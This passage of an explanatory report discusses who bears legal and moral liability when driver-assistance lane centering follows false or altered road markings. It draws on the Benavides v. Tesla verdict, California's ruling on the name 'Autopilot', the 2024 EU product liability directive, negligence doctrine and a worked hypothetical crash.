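Tesla argued that distracted driving is an obvious danger. Judge Beth Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that reasonable people could disagree about whether that was obvious. *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account by the defence law firm WSHB, explains that Bloom dismissed the claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation before trial. The design and warning claims went to a jury.

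In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury put Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share was $23.1 million. Tesla also owed Benavides Leon's estate $19.5 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) describes this as the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

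Tesla's *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) makes the best case for the carmaker. Tesla argues that McGee alone caused the crash, that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator, and that no car can be foolproof. It warns that verdicts like this will discourage carmakers from adding safety features, because a feature that protects many drivers may embolden a few reckless ones. Tesla also argues that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory award, which would limit them to about $128 million here.

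Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. A manufacturers' association supported the appeal (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to build safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). In November, Tesla was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

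Tesla's argument about discouraging safety features is stronger for automatic emergency braking, which clearly prevents crashes, than for lane centering, which has shown little added benefit over lane keeping assistance.

Autopilot did not misread a lane in this case, so the verdict is only a rough guide to cases where it does. Causation could be easier to prove in those cases if the car itself steered off the road. But the car's data might help plaintiffs less. Here the plaintiffs had data showing that the car had detected the obstacles, while a car that follows a false line may record only that it stayed in its lane.

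### Shared fault, and the name "Autopilot"

McGee's victims were bystanders, but when an injured driver sues, the driver's own share of the fault reduces the award. According to Marquette Law School, a driver found 67% responsible would get nothing in most states. California is one of the exceptions, and a driver there could recover the remaining 33%.

That rule applied to the suit by Walter Huang's family, who sued both Tesla and the state of California. Tesla settled with them for an undisclosed sum in April 2024, just before trial. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes that settlement and an earlier trial in which a jury cleared Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash. The driver in that crash had been drinking. Because the Huang family's case against Tesla settled, no jury decided whether a system that follows a worn line into a barrier is defective.

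A product's name can also shape what consumers expect of it. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that Tesla's marketing use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading and violated state law. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) says the department gave Tesla 60 days to address the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing and kept its licence, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

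Tesla also sued to reverse the ruling. It argued that nobody could buy or use these features without seeing repeated statements that the features don't make the car autonomous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026).

The threat to Tesla's licence led it to change the name within about two months, while the Benavides suit began in 2021 and is still on appeal. Private suits over Tesla's self-driving claims have also become harder to combine. In October 2026, a US appeals court threw out an order that had allowed California customers to sue as a class (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026).

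### When a criminal altered the road

A maker sued over a crash on an altered road can argue that a third party's crime caused it, a defence Tesla lacked in Benavides. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, gives the usual approach for negligence. An intentional crime generally breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant should have realised that it was creating an opportunity for such a crime, or unless the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent.

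A product isn't defective merely because its maker could foresee a crime involving it. In 1986, Diane Elsroth died after taking a Tylenol capsule that someone had filled with cyanide. Poisoned capsules had killed seven people in 1982, so the maker knew of the danger. But a federal judge ruled for the company in *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), because it had used several tamper-resistant seals and no package could be completely tamper-proof.

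A carmaker could make the same argument about road patches, and add that nobody has confirmed an attack on an ordinary driver. The argument is good when the attacker used a patch computed to fool one particular network. It is much weaker for tape or painted lines, because tar seams and old markings cause the same error without any crime, so the carmaker had to deal with that error anyway.

States also differ on whether the maker can assign part of the damages to the criminal. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court held that Wal-Mart, sued over poor security after a shooting in its car park, could not reduce its share by blaming the gunman. Florida's legislature changed this rule in 2023 for property owners and operators, but not for product makers.

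### The new European rules

The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) requires EU countries to apply new rules from December 9, 2026. The rules cover only products that reach the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so older cars stay under the 1985 directive.

A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

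Several provisions matter for a misread marking:

- **Software** counts as a product, whether it comes installed in a car or over the internet, and its developer counts as a manufacturer.
- **Updates** extend the maker's responsibility. A car stays within the maker's control as long as the maker can update its software. The maker can't escape liability by showing that the car was fine when sold if the defect results from a missing update that was necessary for safety.
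- **Cybersecurity** requirements that affect safety are among the things a court considers when it decides whether a product is defective.
- **A third party's act** does not reduce the maker's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. The victim's own fault can reduce it.

Under the directive, it matters less whether a false line counts as a cyber threat, because the rule on third parties covers any act, including putting tape on the road. The victim still has to show that the car was defective. If the public isn't entitled to expect a car to withstand a certain trick, the maker isn't liable.

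Makers also have a defence if the state of scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect. A published experiment showing the same failure would make that defence very hard to use.

When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. That could help victims in a case like Mountain View, where investigators couldn't establish why the car steered left.

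### The supplier

A company that supplies a camera and lane detection software may know more about their weaknesses than the carmaker does, and it can correct them for several brands at once. But the carmaker usually decides how fast the car may steer, how to monitor the driver and whether to check the detected lane against a map. A detector that is acceptable for a lane departure warning could be dangerous in a car that uses it to steer.

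Under the EU directive, if a defective component makes the car defective, the victim can claim the full amount from either the supplier or the carmaker without having to work out who did what. The two companies can then settle their shares. A digital service built into the car, such as a feed of traffic data, also counts as a component if the carmaker controls it. By the same reasoning, a map service that lane centering relies on would count too.

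OpenPilot is harder to classify. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but comma.ai sells the device on which OpenPilot runs, so the exemption probably would not apply. A carmaker like Toyota would probably not be liable for OpenPilot's errors, because leaving an add-on technically possible or not prohibiting it does not count as consenting to it.

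### The road authority and the regulator

Road authorities control the markings and can repair them. In California, a public body can be liable for a dangerous condition on its property if it knew or should have known about the condition in time to act. At Mountain View, the state agency had known about the damaged crash cushion for three days but had not replaced it. That failure affected how severe the crash was, regardless of why the car swerved.

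The argument for holding a road authority liable is weaker when someone lays a false line overnight, because the authority has had no chance to find it. Authorities can also argue that they paint lines for people, and that carmakers who build machines to read them should accept roads as they are. English courts have been reluctant to impose liability even for missing markings. In *Gorringe v. Calderdale* (2004), the House of Lords held that the duty to maintain a road did not require a council to restore a "SLOW" marking that had disappeared.

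Regulators have an even smaller duty to compensate. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that people could not sue the government over how the aviation regulator chose to check aircraft before certifying them. A suit against NHTSA for not setting a lane centering standard would probably fail for similar reasons.

That protection is reasonable, since a regulator that had to pay for every bad judgement might hesitate to approve anything. But regulators have a strong duty to prevent harm, because they can require every maker to pay for the same safeguard. Without a binding rule, a maker can refuse. In 2017, the NTSB, which can only make recommendations, asked six carmakers to limit Level 2 systems to suitable conditions. Five replied in time, but Tesla had not replied after 881 days, according to The Almanac, a local newspaper.

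### The person who altered the road

Whoever alters a road to cause a crash deserves the most blame, because that person intends the harm. In England and Wales, it is a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to put anything on or over a road when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. A patch disguised as dirt looks harmless, but the court also considers what the accused knew.

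California's Vehicle Code prohibits unofficial markings on or in view of a highway if they imitate official markings or attempt to direct traffic. This arguably covers strips of sunlight cast from private land.

Criminal law is much less useful for compensating victims. The police may never identify the attacker, few individuals could pay for a serious injury, and liability insurance usually excludes deliberate harm. Some people who alter a road also mean no harm. An artist who paints stripes on a quiet street may be careless or may have had no reason to foresee danger.

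### Control, knowledge and the cheapest precaution

Philosophers often tie responsibility to control, because it is unfair to blame people for outcomes they can't affect. Level 2 drivers have formal control, since they can always override the steering, but that control is worth little if they have only a second to use it. The manufacturer, though absent at the crash, decided in advance how the car would respond to road markings.

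Another view is that people who know about a danger and ignore it deserve more blame than those who could not have known. But a company that will be blamed for what researchers tell it has a reason not to listen. Judging companies by what they should have known removes most of that incentive.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi took a more economic approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), arguing that the costs should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. The American judge Learned Hand had already given a formula for deciding when failing to take a precaution is negligent:

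B < P × L

Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost (B) is less than the harm it is expected to prevent, which is the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by its size (L).

Suppose a carmaker has a million cars on the road and expects false lines to cause 20 crashes over the cars' lifetime, at an average cost of $2 million each, or $40 million in total. A software change that costs $10 million and prevents half of these crashes avoids $20 million in crash costs, so the carmaker should adopt it. Inspecting every road for false lines each week would cost far more, and another warning to drivers would be cheap but prevent few crashes.

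If the maker expected only four crashes, the same change would save $4 million, and under the formula nobody would have a duty to make it. The victims would still lose $8 million. If the maker has to pay them anyway, it can spread the cost across all its buyers at $8 per car. This is a good reason to require compensation even when nobody is to blame.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. She argued that the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

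*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* gives some support to Elish's argument. Participants in its experiments blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to avoid. But sometimes the nearest human is at fault. McGee had his foot on the accelerator while reaching for a phone, and it was reasonable to blame him. Elish's argument doesn't excuse every driver, but it is a reason to check how much control the driver had.

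### One invented crash

A driver and her passenger are travelling at 72 km/h with lane centering on. The driver is watching the road but has both hands off the wheel, which the manual forbids. The night before, someone laid white tape that leads off the road at a bend. The car follows the tape, leaves its lane within a second and hits a tree. Two years earlier, before this car was built, researchers had sent the maker a video of the same system following such tape. The maker replied that drivers can override the steering and changed nothing. The police never find out who laid the tape.

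Suppose the driver and the passenger each lose $1 million, and a court finds the car defective. It puts 50% of the fault on the person who laid the tape, 30% on the maker and 20% on the driver. What the maker owes depends on the legal rule:

| Rule | Maker pays the passenger | Maker pays the driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The maker pays only its own share of everyone's fault | $300,000 | $300,000 |
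| The court divides fault only between the maker and the driver | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| EU directive, with a 20% reduction for the driver's own fault | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |

Under the first rule, half of the losses fall on the victims because nobody can collect from the person who laid the tape. The EU rule seems fairest here, especially to the passenger, who did nothing wrong. The maker knew about the danger, could have reduced it and can spread the cost. The EU rule would be harder to defend if the maker had already done everything reasonable, but in that case a court should be less willing to call the car defective.

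The ethical principles agree fairly well on the original facts but disagree when the facts change. The table leaves out the person who laid the tape, who is most to blame in every version.

| Change to the facts | By control | By knowledge | By cheapest precaution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Mostly the maker | The maker | The maker |
| Nobody had told the maker | Mostly the maker | Nobody, unless the maker should have known | The maker, if a simple test would have revealed the problem |
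| Someone had reported the tape to the road authority the day before | The maker and the road authority | The maker and the road authority | The road authority, which only had to remove it |
| The car had swerved at the same tape a week earlier with the same driver | The maker and the driver | The maker and the driver | The driver, who only had to switch the system off there |

A driver's knowledge reduces the maker's share of the blame only if it is specific. A driver who knows that the car swerves at a particular bend can easily avoid a crash there, but if she knows only from the manual that the car might misread any road, her only option is never to use a feature she paid for.

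In all these versions, the police know about the tape. If it had come loose before they arrived, they would find a car against a tree and a driver who admits that her hands were off the wheel. The car's data might show the car in the middle of its lane until the crash. Unless the car had stored camera images, or someone remembered the researchers' video, the driver would probably take all the blame.
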